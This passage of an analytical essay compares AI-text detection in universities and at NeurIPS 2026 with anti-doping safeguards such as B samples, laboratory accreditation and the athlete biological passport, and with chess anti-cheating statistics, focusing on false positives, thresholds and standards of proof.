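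Roche began working with WADA in 2004, while its drug CERA was still in clinical trials, and sent data and samples so that scientists could develop a test, according to Cyclingnews' *Manufacturer helped WADA with CERA test*. The Italian cyclist Riccardo Riccò tested positive for CERA during the Tour de France in July 2008. Retests with a new blood test later caught others, including Stefan Schumacher and Leonardo Piepoli.

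Roche did not add a special molecule to Mircera to make the drug easy to detect, although WADA's president, John Fahey, said it had, according to Bleacher Report's *Roche Spokesperson Denies Planting Secret Molecule in Mircera*. Such a molecule would have been a watermark in a drug. Roche's *Statement* (2008) explained that laboratories could tell Mircera from natural EPO by its structure, and that the company had only supplied samples and testing materials.

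WADA's claim to have been ahead of the dopers was also too generous. *CERA's shadow casts doubt* (Stokes, 2008) found that the EU had approved Mircera in July 2007, almost a year before Riccò's positive test, and that by December 2008 nobody had tested samples taken before that summer for the drug. Athletes could have used it for a whole season with little risk of being caught. The early start still made a large difference, since ordinary EPO had been on sale for more than a decade before laboratories could detect it.

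WADA and the pharmaceutical industry formalized this cooperation in July 2010. IFPMA, the industry's international federation, describes an agreement under which companies share information from the early stages of research so that tests can be ready sooner. Roche was the first company to sign its own agreement, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

### Why suppliers cooperate

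A drug company loses little by helping WADA. Roche makes its money from kidney patients, and a doping scandal is bad publicity. Once laboratories have samples of a drug and a working test, they can use the test without the company's help. By contrast, a tester checking for a watermark needs the AI company's key or detector every time, and many of the people who dislike the watermark are the company's customers. An AI company that marked its text while its rivals didn't would risk losing those customers. The EU's law reduces that risk by putting the same duty on every company that offers such systems there.

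Neither approach works against a supplier that sets out to avoid detection, as BALCO did with its steroid THG. Companies that sell software for disguising AI text have no reason to preserve a watermark, and a student who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid one without a supplier's help.

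## Setting the threshold and handling a positive result

Lecturers usually have no watermark to check, so those who test essays for AI rely on detectors, which return a score. Their university has to decide how high a score must be to flag an essay, and what to do with students whose essays are flagged.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose a university checks 10,000 scripts and AI wrote 20% of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI scripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 1,800 guilty students and 80 innocent ones, so about 4% of the flagged students are innocent. If AI wrote only 2% of the scripts, the same detector will flag 180 guilty students and 98 innocent ones, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent.

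The odds that AI wrote a flagged script are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds by 90. If AI wrote 20% of scripts, the odds rise from 1:4 to 90:4, but if it wrote 2%, they rise from 1:49 to 90:49, which is less than two to one.

A university can raise the threshold to protect honest students, but it will then miss more AI scripts. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%:

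| Share of scripts AI wrote | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 guilty, 80 honest | 1,400 guilty, 8 honest |
| 2% | 180 guilty, 98 honest | 140 guilty, 10 honest |

At 2% prevalence, the stricter threshold flags 88 fewer honest students and misses 40 more cheats, so it is easy to choose. At 20%, it flags 72 fewer honest students and misses 400 more cheats, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to use it.

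Universities rarely know the prevalence. The *Advisory* (2026) from Mount Royal University in Canada reports that, with the same error rates, the chance that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on prevalence. The lower figure assumes a prevalence of about 1%, which is hard to believe for most unsupervised essays now. But prevalence falls when checking works. In the course where Pangram flagged 42% of responses one term and 6% the next, students had learned about the checks. If the true prevalence fell that far, the share of flags that are wrong would rise from about 1.5% to about 15% for the detector in this example. A lecturer who has deterred most cheating should therefore trust each remaining flag less.

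A detector's settings matter as much as the choice of product. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that GPTZero's false-positive rate on admissions essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed the confidence threshold and also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism, also has an AI detector that reports the percentage of a text it classes as AI-written. This percentage is easy to misread as the probability that the student cheated. Since July 2024 Turnitin has shown an asterisk in place of any score between 0 and 20%, because false positives are more common there. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, cite one American college that investigates any paper scoring 25% or more, only just above that range.

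Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, report that some universities now set explicit score thresholds above which students may face disciplinary action, and that a trade has grown up in selling score checks to anxious students. Honest students can use these checks to learn beforehand that their work might be falsely flagged, but cheats can also use them to keep rewording an essay until its score drops below the threshold.

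### Forty essays

A student may hand in 40 essays over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays, the chance that an honest student gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

This assumes that the errors are independent, so that a false flag on one essay doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful, because the same student wrote all 40 essays. If 10,000 honest students each write 40 essays, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate will make about 2,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, they will fall on about 1,800 students, most of whom will get only one. But if they all fall on the 100 students whose prose most resembles a chatbot's, each of those students will get about 20. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, 100 honest students will appear to cheat habitually.

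Real detectors' errors seem to be partly correlated, at least when several detectors judge the same text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, each on scientific abstracts that a different AI model had rewritten. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts and counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. This falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent and 1% if they had been identical.

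The same caution applies to adding a new detector for each new AI model. Nakajima and Mizuno instead trained one detector on rewrites by all 23 models. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed about a third of the newest model's rewrites.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

The best-documented case of using a detector to make consequential decisions about people comes from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. In 2026 the chairs of its track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing "or similar peripheral changes", and had to declare how they had used it. The chairs enforced this with the detector Pangram, as described in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026).

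Pangram 3.3.2 divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word.

Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran Pangram on other collections for comparison. One collection was the 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

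| Papers | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

Human writing habits can't have changed enough between 2025 and 2026 to explain the jump, so AI use in these tracks must have risen sharply.

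#### The change of window size

The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a 300-word window when only a few sentences in it came from a chatbot, so they tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. To see how much AI text the smaller windows would miss, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers. Their average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows.

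They settled on a 100-word window. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%, though the papers themselves were unchanged. A threshold of "90% AI" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the window size. The choice was also lenient, since three of the ten papers that ChatGPT wrote scored below 90%.

#### Rejections and requests for proof

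The chairs then combined the scores with other information about the authors:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or an author had another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
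| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June 2026 to show that they had followed the policy. They had to share an online version history and identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence if authors justified it.

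The policy authors had accepted didn't tell them to keep a version history. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of drawing fine distinctions, and that people who use AI extensively should document it. This expectation is fair to someone who knows they used AI heavily, but much less fair to someone who wrote the paper without AI in a program that keeps no history.

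The 50% rule could also penalise honesty. An author who truthfully denied using AI would lose the paper at a score of 50%, while someone who admitted to copy-editing with AI was normally safe up to 80%. The chairs presumably treated a high score after a denial as a sign of lying, which is correct if the score is accurate. The rule about authors with another rejected paper has a similar flaw, because if Pangram wrongly flags an author's style in one paper, it will probably do so in another.

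#### How much the checks proved

The chairs tested whether Pangram would flag uses of AI that the policy allowed. They took one random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 do various tasks with it, from proofreading it to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less.

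These results are reassuring, but ten passages is a very small sample. Even if Pangram flagged a quarter of all proofread passages, it would have about a 6% chance of flagging none out of ten. The test also covered only one AI model, and authors use many to polish their prose.

The 159 older papers are stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.9% of papers would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 159, and it would wrongly flag about 18 of 969 honest papers. The chairs ran this comparison with the default windows and published no equivalent for the 100-word windows on which they based the rejections. Requiring nearly every window to be flagged protects an author against scattered errors, but not against errors that a consistent style causes throughout a paper.

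The most serious doubt is whether FAccT papers from 2022 are a fair comparison for position papers from 2026. FAccT's 2022 authors had never read chatbot prose, whereas the 2026 authors had been reading it for years, and the rules let them polish their papers with AI. Bassett and colleagues object to detector tests in general because developers measure false positives on old human writing, and nobody knows whether current writing resembles it closely enough. The chairs had no 2026 position papers known to be human-written, so they couldn't measure how often Pangram wrongly flagged the people they were judging.

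Still, the rejections probably included few authors who had used no AI. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the same version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. Even the top of their confidence interval, 0.11%, would mean about one false flag among 969 papers. Newer writing habits may have raised that rate by an unknown amount, but it would have to be many times higher to account for a sizeable share of the rejections. Authors who wrote the argument themselves and let AI reword it heavily were at greater risk, and the chairs concede that these authors often can't be told apart from those who broke the policy.

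The check's miss rate also varied by AI model and by field. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested this version on AI-rewritten abstracts, it missed 6.5% of those from GPT-5 and 79.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45% in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

### Sport's safeguards after a positive test

#### The B sample

An athlete who asks for an analysis of the B sample may attend or send a representative. If the B sample doesn't confirm the first result, the case based on that result is normally dropped. In 2006 a B sample cleared the American sprinter Marion Jones, whose A sample had tested positive for EPO. It cleared her only of that positive test, and a year later she admitted having used the designer steroid THG in earlier seasons.

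The B sample catches errors that affect only one bottle, such as a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory, but not errors that affect both. The British runner Diane Modahl received a four-year ban after both her samples from a 1994 meeting in Lisbon showed abnormal testosterone. She won her appeal in 1995 after experts showed that bacteria could have produced the testosterone in her urine, which had been left unrefrigerated.

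Running the same detector on the same essay again offers less protection than a B sample. The software applies the same calculation to the same words, so a style that caused a false positive once will cause it again. A repeat might reveal that someone had uploaded the wrong file, but a second flag doesn't change the odds of guilt.

A different detector is better, but it helps less than it seems to if it shares some of the first detector's errors. Suppose a second detector flags 95% of the 180 guilty students who were flagged, along with 98 honest ones, at 2% prevalence. If its errors were independent and it flagged 1% of honest scripts, it would flag 171 of the guilty students and about one of the honest ones. If it shared half of the first detector's errors, it would flag 171 guilty students and 49 honest ones, so more than a fifth of the students flagged by both detectors would be innocent.

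Bassett and colleagues rightly point out that detectors trained on similar material can make the same mistake, so the true counterpart of a B sample would be separate evidence of how the student produced the essay, such as its drafts. They also compare agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. That comparison is too harsh, since detectors do well on texts of known origin and phrenologists never passed such a test.

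#### Accredited laboratories

WADA accredits around 30 laboratories and checks them partly with the blind samples described earlier. Hearing panels then presume that an accredited laboratory followed the correct procedure. An athlete can overturn this presumption by showing a departure from the rules that could reasonably have caused the finding, after which officials must prove that it didn't. In 2006, for example, the Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze escaped a ban for testosterone because one analyst had worked on both his samples, which the rules then forbade.

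Nobody accredits AI-text detectors. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular audits with published results, according to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, but no institution can require these audits. Companies also replace their detectors often. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so an author whose paper NeurIPS rejected can no longer run it through the version that flagged it.

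Athletes can get the laboratory's documents, but students often see nothing comparable. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, notes that Turnitin shows its AI result to the instructor but not the student. An AI score also gives neither of them a source to compare with the student's work, as a plagiarism report does.

#### The standard of proof

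Anti-doping officials must prove an offence to a panel's comfortable satisfaction, and a laboratory finding normally does this because the presence of a steroid in the athlete's sample is itself the offence. Universities generally use a lower standard, the balance of probabilities, but a detector score still tends to fall short of it. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal, for its article *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, that instructors need evidence beyond a detector score to meet that standard.

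Bassett and colleagues argue that no detector score can show that a student more likely than not cheated. On the arithmetic alone they are wrong, since 96% of flagged students in the first example were guilty. But that figure depends on how many of the other students cheated. The same essay with the same score would be weaker evidence in a class where fewer students cheated, and a student shouldn't be convicted because of what classmates did. A university can avoid this by using a flag only as a reason to look for evidence about the individual.

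#### Appeals

An athlete in an international case can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which is independent of the body that brought the charge and can rehear the whole case. Officials and WADA can appeal too, as WADA did in Sinner's clostebol case. At NeurIPS, by contrast, the chairs who chose the thresholds also judged the evidence from the 123 authors.

Students normally appeal within the university first, and may then go to court. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, warns universities that recent cases show the risk of relying too heavily on detectors. It advises them to let students challenge a detector's reliability at the hearing.

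Two American cases show the value of corroborating a detector's flag. In early 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had punished after Turnitin flagged an essay. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to order a high school to lift a student's punishment while his lawsuit continued. Turnitin had flagged his work too, but his teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed that he had spent far less time on it than his classmates had on theirs, and the work cited books that didn't exist.

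### Who is wrongly accused

In an early study from 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of non-native English speakers' exam essays on average, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 non-native essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would be expected to flag no more than about three of the same essays. When the researchers reworded the non-native essays with a richer vocabulary, the average rate of false flags fell to about 12%.

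The problem doesn't seem to be inherent in detection, since Pangram reports no false flags on those 91 essays. But the Kazakh test described earlier shows that a low average false-positive rate on English prose doesn't guarantee a low rate for other writers.

The evidence about other groups is thinner. Davis says studies have found a higher Turnitin false-positive rate for neurodivergent students. Mount Royal University expects the same for them, for scientific writing and for users of assistive tools, but it bases this on how detectors work, not on measured rates. The risk from Grammarly, a common writing aid, is clearer. Turnitin acknowledges that it will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features, and many students can't tell those features from the grammar checker.

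University records show that accusations of AI use often fail. At Washington State University, a third of the AI cases that went to hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor's only evidence was a detector result. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed around a quarter. Neither figure measures how many students were innocent, because a board that lacks evidence must clear guilty students too, and some honest students accept a penalty to avoid a hearing.

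An accusation can harm even a student who is eventually cleared. At Australian Catholic University, some students waited months for a decision, with their results withheld. Mount Royal University cites work that links false accusations to anxiety, depression and social isolation.

### Universities that stopped using detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, and the Australian National University followed on 1 January 2024. The University of Waterloo stopped using it in September 2025, after the detector scored human-written text as 100% AI in the university's own tests. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) spoke to nine South African universities. Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many stressed that a detector's result is not conclusive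 evidence. By October 2026, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* described US universities also moving away from detectors, even though chatbots had made large-scale cheating easier than ever.

Davis gives a simple calculation as one reason for Washington State's decision. Turnitin checked 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags if every piece were human-written. If AI wrote a fifth of them, there would still be about 1,190 false flags, far more than hearing boards could examine with care.

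The retreat from AI detectors is based partly on old evidence. Mount Royal University recommends against all AI detectors, but the independent tests it cites date from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50% to 7.9% after simple changes a student might make, such as varying sentence lengths and adding spelling mistakes. The best detectors of 2026 do far better. A university whose only option is Turnitin may still be right to switch it off, but the old tests are a poor reason to reject every detector.

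Dropping a detector also leaves lecturers to rely on their own suspicions. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a forum post by Washington State faculty, complained that the decision came mid-semester without warning, and that teachers of online and writing-heavy courses had too little help with widespread cheating. Lecturers' judgement isn't clearly better than a detector's. Davis cites research in which even regular AI users who were good at spotting AI text wrongly accused human writers at least 4% of the time. Washington State therefore tells instructors that suspicion isn't enough for a finding either, and wants them to redesign assignments so that at least part of the work is secure against AI.

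## Comparing people with their own past record

Lecturers often suspect AI use when a student's work suddenly changes, such as from clumsy prose in October to polished prose in March. Anti-doping officials have a formal procedure for comparing athletes with their own past records, the Athlete Biological Passport, which lets them ban an athlete even when no laboratory has found a drug.

### Why one limit for everyone didn't work

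The passport grew out of attempts to control EPO, which makes the body produce more red blood cells. In the 1990s laboratories had no test for it, so cycling and skiing measured haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, and barred anyone above 50% from starting. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* recounts how this rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia the day before the finish.

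A single haematocrit limit is unfair because natural levels vary. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, cite research in which about 10% of elite male rowers had a natural haematocrit above 51%. A rider with a natural level of 42%, however, could take EPO until he reached 49% and still be allowed to start. Cycling's world governing body therefore began tracking each rider's own blood values in 2008, and WADA adopted the method in 2009. This method, the athlete biological passport, now has separate modules for blood doping, steroids and growth hormone, according to ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026).

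### How the software sets an athlete's range

The blood module relies mainly on two numbers. The first is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. The second, the OFF-score, combines haemoglobin with reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 146 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% reticulocytes (new red cells) has an OFF-score of 86. After a course of EPO, the extra red cells remain for weeks, but the body responds by making fewer new ones. If haemoglobin is then 160 and reticulocytes are 0.4%, the OFF-score rises to 122. A transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood has a similar effect.

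To judge a new reading, the software starts with the range found in comparable athletes and moves towards the athlete's own values as tests accumulate. Let μ be the population mean, *B* the variance between people's true levels, and *W* the variance of one person's readings from day to day. After *n* tests with an average of *m*, a simple version of the calculation is

predicted mean = (μ ÷ *B* + *n* × *m* ÷ *W*) ÷ (1 ÷ *B* + *n* ÷ *W*)

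predicted variance = *W* + 1 ÷ (1 ÷ *B* + *n* ÷ *W*)

The predicted mean is a weighted average of the population's mean and the athlete's own, which gets more weight with every test. The predicted variance is the ordinary day-to-day variation plus the remaining uncertainty about the athlete's true level, and that uncertainty shrinks as the number of tests grows.

Suppose haemoglobin averages 146 in the population, with a standard deviation of 8 between people and 5 within one person. Before a person's first test, the predicted reading has a mean of 146 and a variance of 5² + 8² = 89, so its standard deviation is 9.4. About 99% of clean first readings should fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, which is between 122 and 170, so a first reading of 160 passes.

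After five tests averaging 140, the predicted mean is 140.4 and the standard deviation is 5.4. The range has narrowed to between 126 and 154, so the software flags a reading of 160.

According to Dragčević and colleagues, the real software also adjusts the starting range for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and altitude, and treats the day-to-day variation as uncertain too. When scientists tested an early version on volunteers taking EPO, personal limits caught up to 11 times as many doped samples as a single haemoglobin limit with the same false-positive rate.

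### From a flag to a ban

A flag only starts a review, because the software will flag some clean athletes by chance. It flags any reading outside the 99% range, which should include about one clean reading in 100. An innocent athlete with 20 tests would have about an 18% chance of at least one flag on a single marker. By 2020 officials were collecting more than 30,000 blood samples a year for passports, enough to produce about 300 flags by chance even if every athlete were clean.

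Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)*, an expert who doesn't know the athlete's identity weighs doping against normal variation and illness as explanations for the readings. If the expert answers "likely doping", two more experts examine the same data without seeing the first opinion. If all three agree, they study the laboratory documents and write a joint report, and the athlete gets a chance to explain. Officials can bring a charge on the passport alone only if all three experts still agree after reading the explanation. If one of them has doubts, officials can test the athlete further or look for other evidence.

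WADA also protects athletes who win their cases. They start a new passport, and future experts see the old one only after agreeing that the new one shows likely doping.

The Kenyan runner Daniel Wanjiru, who won the 2017 London Marathon, received a four-year ban because of changes in his blood record, without a positive test. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Negative tests; positive for doping* (2022) reports that his 13th blood sample was normal, his 14th had unusually high haemoglobin, and his 15th was normal again. The experts agreed that only blood manipulation could explain the spike. The normal samples on either side strengthened the case against him, since a lasting medical condition would probably have affected them too.

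In New Zealand, by contrast, three experts agreed that an athlete had doped, and the athlete submitted academic research in response. Two experts dismissed it, but the third began to have doubts, and officials dropped the case. Requiring unanimity makes false accusations less likely, though three experts looking at the same readings can all make the same mistake.

Expert agreement doesn't guarantee a conviction either. Tennis officials charged Simona Halep, a former world number one, over a positive test and, separately, over a suspicious blood sample in her passport. In 2024 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) cut her ban from four years to nine months and dismissed the passport charge.

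### Altitude, training and other innocent causes

Haemoglobin concentration depends on both red cells and plasma, the liquid part of the blood. Dehydration raises the concentration, and heavy endurance training lowers it by adding plasma. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* tested ten elite cyclists monthly for a year. Harder training over the five days before a test lowered haemoglobin, but every reading stayed within the rider's own range.

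Correcting for plasma is difficult. *Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes* (2024) compared 20 elite cross-country skiers with 20 moderately trained people. The software initially flagged 12 readings. A statistical correction for plasma explained six of them but produced 19 new flags.

Altitude matters more. Dragčević and colleagues cite an analysis in which haemoglobin rose by up to about 9.4 grams per litre after exposure roughly equivalent to 17 days at 2,500 metres. In the example above, such a rise would increase a clean athlete's chance of exceeding the upper limit of 154 from 0.5% to about 20%. After the athlete comes down, reticulocytes fall, as they do when someone stops taking EPO.

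Experts therefore consider where an athlete has been training. The review *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* concludes that the personal limits are fairly robust. But a doper can also use an altitude camp as a plausible excuse.

### Small doses and cyclists' blood after 2008

A doper who knows about the passport can take smaller doses to avoid being flagged. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that the passport software flagged none of ten athletes who took small doses of EPO twice a week for eight weeks. The researchers took no blood after dosing ended, when falling reticulocytes (immature red cells) might have exposed some of the athletes. Doses like these can raise total haemoglobin mass by up to 10%, and a 5% rise is enough to improve performance. Small doses can also hide a transfusion by keeping up the production of new red cells, which a transfusion would otherwise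 suppress.

The passport is much better at detecting larger doses, and it identified 91.3% of users in the trial reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*. The researchers warn that it would probably catch fewer in practice, because dopers can use lower doses and officials don't know when they took them. Widening the limits to allow for altitude or illness would make small doses even harder to detect.

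The steroid module also separates dopers from others only moderately well. In *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport*, Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2026) combined its markers into one score and tested it on 3,905 athletes, 286 of whom had been sanctioned. Their better version gave a sanctioned athlete a higher score than an unsanctioned one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be higher, since some unsanctioned athletes had probably doped without getting caught.

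Very high and very low reticulocyte readings, which suggest that riders are starting and stopping large doses of EPO, became much rarer among professional cyclists after 2008. Part of this decline came earlier, after laboratories introduced a urine test for EPO. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 doping violations from the passport since 2009 and suggests that the passport has also reduced the scale of doping. Smaller swings in blood values could mean fewer dopers or smaller doses, and the values alone can't show how much each contributed. But riders who moved to smaller doses probably gained less from doping than before.

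### Chess players and their ratings

Chess officials have policed computer help for longer than universities have. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, and a player can use one by looking at a phone for a few seconds. A move, like a sentence in an essay, is the same whether a person or a computer produced it.

Chess also has a long-running record of every serious player's strength, the Elo rating, which rises when the player wins and falls when the player loses. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has a system that estimates a player's strength from their moves and compares the estimate with their official rating, as Oxera's *Computer move?* explains.

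An engine first evaluates the available moves in each position. From the games of many other players, the system then estimates how likely someone with the given rating is to choose each move. An obvious recapture might have a probability of 95%, while the best move in a quiet position might have 30%. If *p* is the probability of choosing the engine's favourite move in a position, one test is

z = (actual matches − sum of all *p*) ÷ √(sum of all *p* × (1 − *p*))

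Suppose a player makes 270 relevant moves in a tournament and has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each. The expected number of matches is 135, with a standard deviation of about 8.2. A player who matches the engine 160 times has a z-score of about 3. Regan also tests how often players choose a move of equal value and how much their mistakes weaken their positions.

#### How FIDE uses the statistics

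FIDE, the international chess federation, separates a quick screening from a full test (Regan 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). In a large group, some high screening scores are normal. *Article on Fair Play*, from the British chess league 4NCL, gives a screening list of 1,097 names in which 50 is an average score. On that list, 18 scores were 60 or more and 26 were below 40, about what chance would produce.

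The full test needs a much higher threshold. FIDE's is a z of 4.5, according to *FIDE: Advanced Cheat Detection Algorithms*, a blog post on the playing site Chess.com. An honest player should exceed this about once in 300,000 tests. Chess.com estimates that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat, a figure repeated in *Chess.com-rapport over Hans Niemann*. Among a million players, that would be fewer than 1,400 cheats. With a 1% false-positive rate, like that of the passport's flag, about 10,000 honest players would be accused, compared with about three at FIDE's threshold.

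FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) presume that a player above the threshold has cheated unless the player proves otherwise. This is harsher than the passport procedure, in which three experts must rule out innocent explanations before officials bring a charge. Under FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018), investigators also considered physical evidence and witnesses' observations, and had to reach the same standard of "comfortable satisfaction" as doping panels.

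Statistics often guide officials to better evidence. *Anti-Cheating Regulations To Keep Cheating Away* (Mohite, 2022) describes a grandmaster in his late fifties who entered the world's top 50 after gaining about 150 rating points in two years. This was Igors Rausis, whose rise had made officials suspicious, but his career ended only after a phone was found in a tournament toilet in 2019 and he confessed.

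#### Hans Niemann

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. Niemann said he had cheated online at 12 and 16, but never in person. He said he had cheated in tournaments with prize money only when he was 12.

In a 72-page report that October, Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, including some for prize money (Doggers, *Chess.com*). According to Deseret News (2022), he was already 17 during some of these games, streamed 25 of them, and had confessed privately to a Chess.com executive in 2020.

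Chess.com's report found Hans Niemann's rapid rise in in-person chess remarkable but acknowledged "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" that he had cheated in those games, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chess website finds Hans Niemann likely cheated ‘much more’*. Chess.com had much more evidence to examine for online games, including what a player's browser was doing and whether the player spent as long on easy moves as on hard ones, according to Chess Arena. Chess.com also had a commercial interest in Magnus Carlsen because it was buying his company at the time, so its caution about the in-person games is more persuasive than suspicion would have been.

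FIDE (2021) allows organisers of supervised online events to disqualify a player without proof of cheating, but the penalty doesn't extend to in-person games unless there is more evidence. FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2* also makes it an offence to accuse someone on the basis of emotion or insufficient data. In 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from a tournament without a valid reason but cleared him of making an unfounded accusation.

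#### Cheating on a few moves

The statistics work best against players who copy the engine throughout a game, but a strong player may need help only at a few critical moments. In the tournament example, someone who consulted an engine on three moves in each of nine games would match it about 13.5 more times than expected. This gives a z of about 1.6, far below 4.5, and one honest player in 20 would also reach it. Small doses of EPO are hard to detect for much the same reason.

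Ratings can also mislead. A rating based on past games can be far too low for a child who is improving quickly, so honest learning can look like cheating. Someone who cheats for long enough gains a higher rating, and after that the same quality of play no longer looks suspicious.

### Sudden changes in marks at Brown

In Serrano's economics course, the average mark fell from 96 on the take-home midterm to 48 on the supervised final. The drop in averages has several possible explanations, because supervision wasn't the only difference. Students had eleven hours for the midterm and three for the final. The course had also grown from about 30 students to 86 after Serrano announced the take-home format, so its students may have differed from those in earlier years.

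Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, looked instead at each student's midterm and final marks together. They assumed that a mark reflects a student's knowledge of the subject plus day-to-day variation. The passport relies on the same kind of assumption about blood values. A harder final or greater anxiety might lower everyone's mark, but students who did better on the midterm should still tend to do better on the final.

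Among the 59 students who took both exams, the correlation between the marks was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Topaz and Bahl's simulations of innocent explanations, the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.7, even after allowing for marks bunched near 100 and for lucky students' marks falling back toward their usual level. Studies from before ChatGPT had found correlations of just under 0.6 between the same people's unsupervised and supervised results.

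Topaz and Bahl also ran a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the final marks among the students. If the real pairing contained information about ability, it would usually produce a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones. They found no sign of this, although the test had a more than 90% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

This rules out the simplest defences, such as general anxiety or a final that was equally harder for everyone. The main remaining possibilities are that many midterm answers weren't the students' own or that the final tested very different knowledge. The convoluted ChatGPT proof that many midterms shared makes the first more likely. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) adds that 22 of the 27 students who left before the final had perfect midterm marks.

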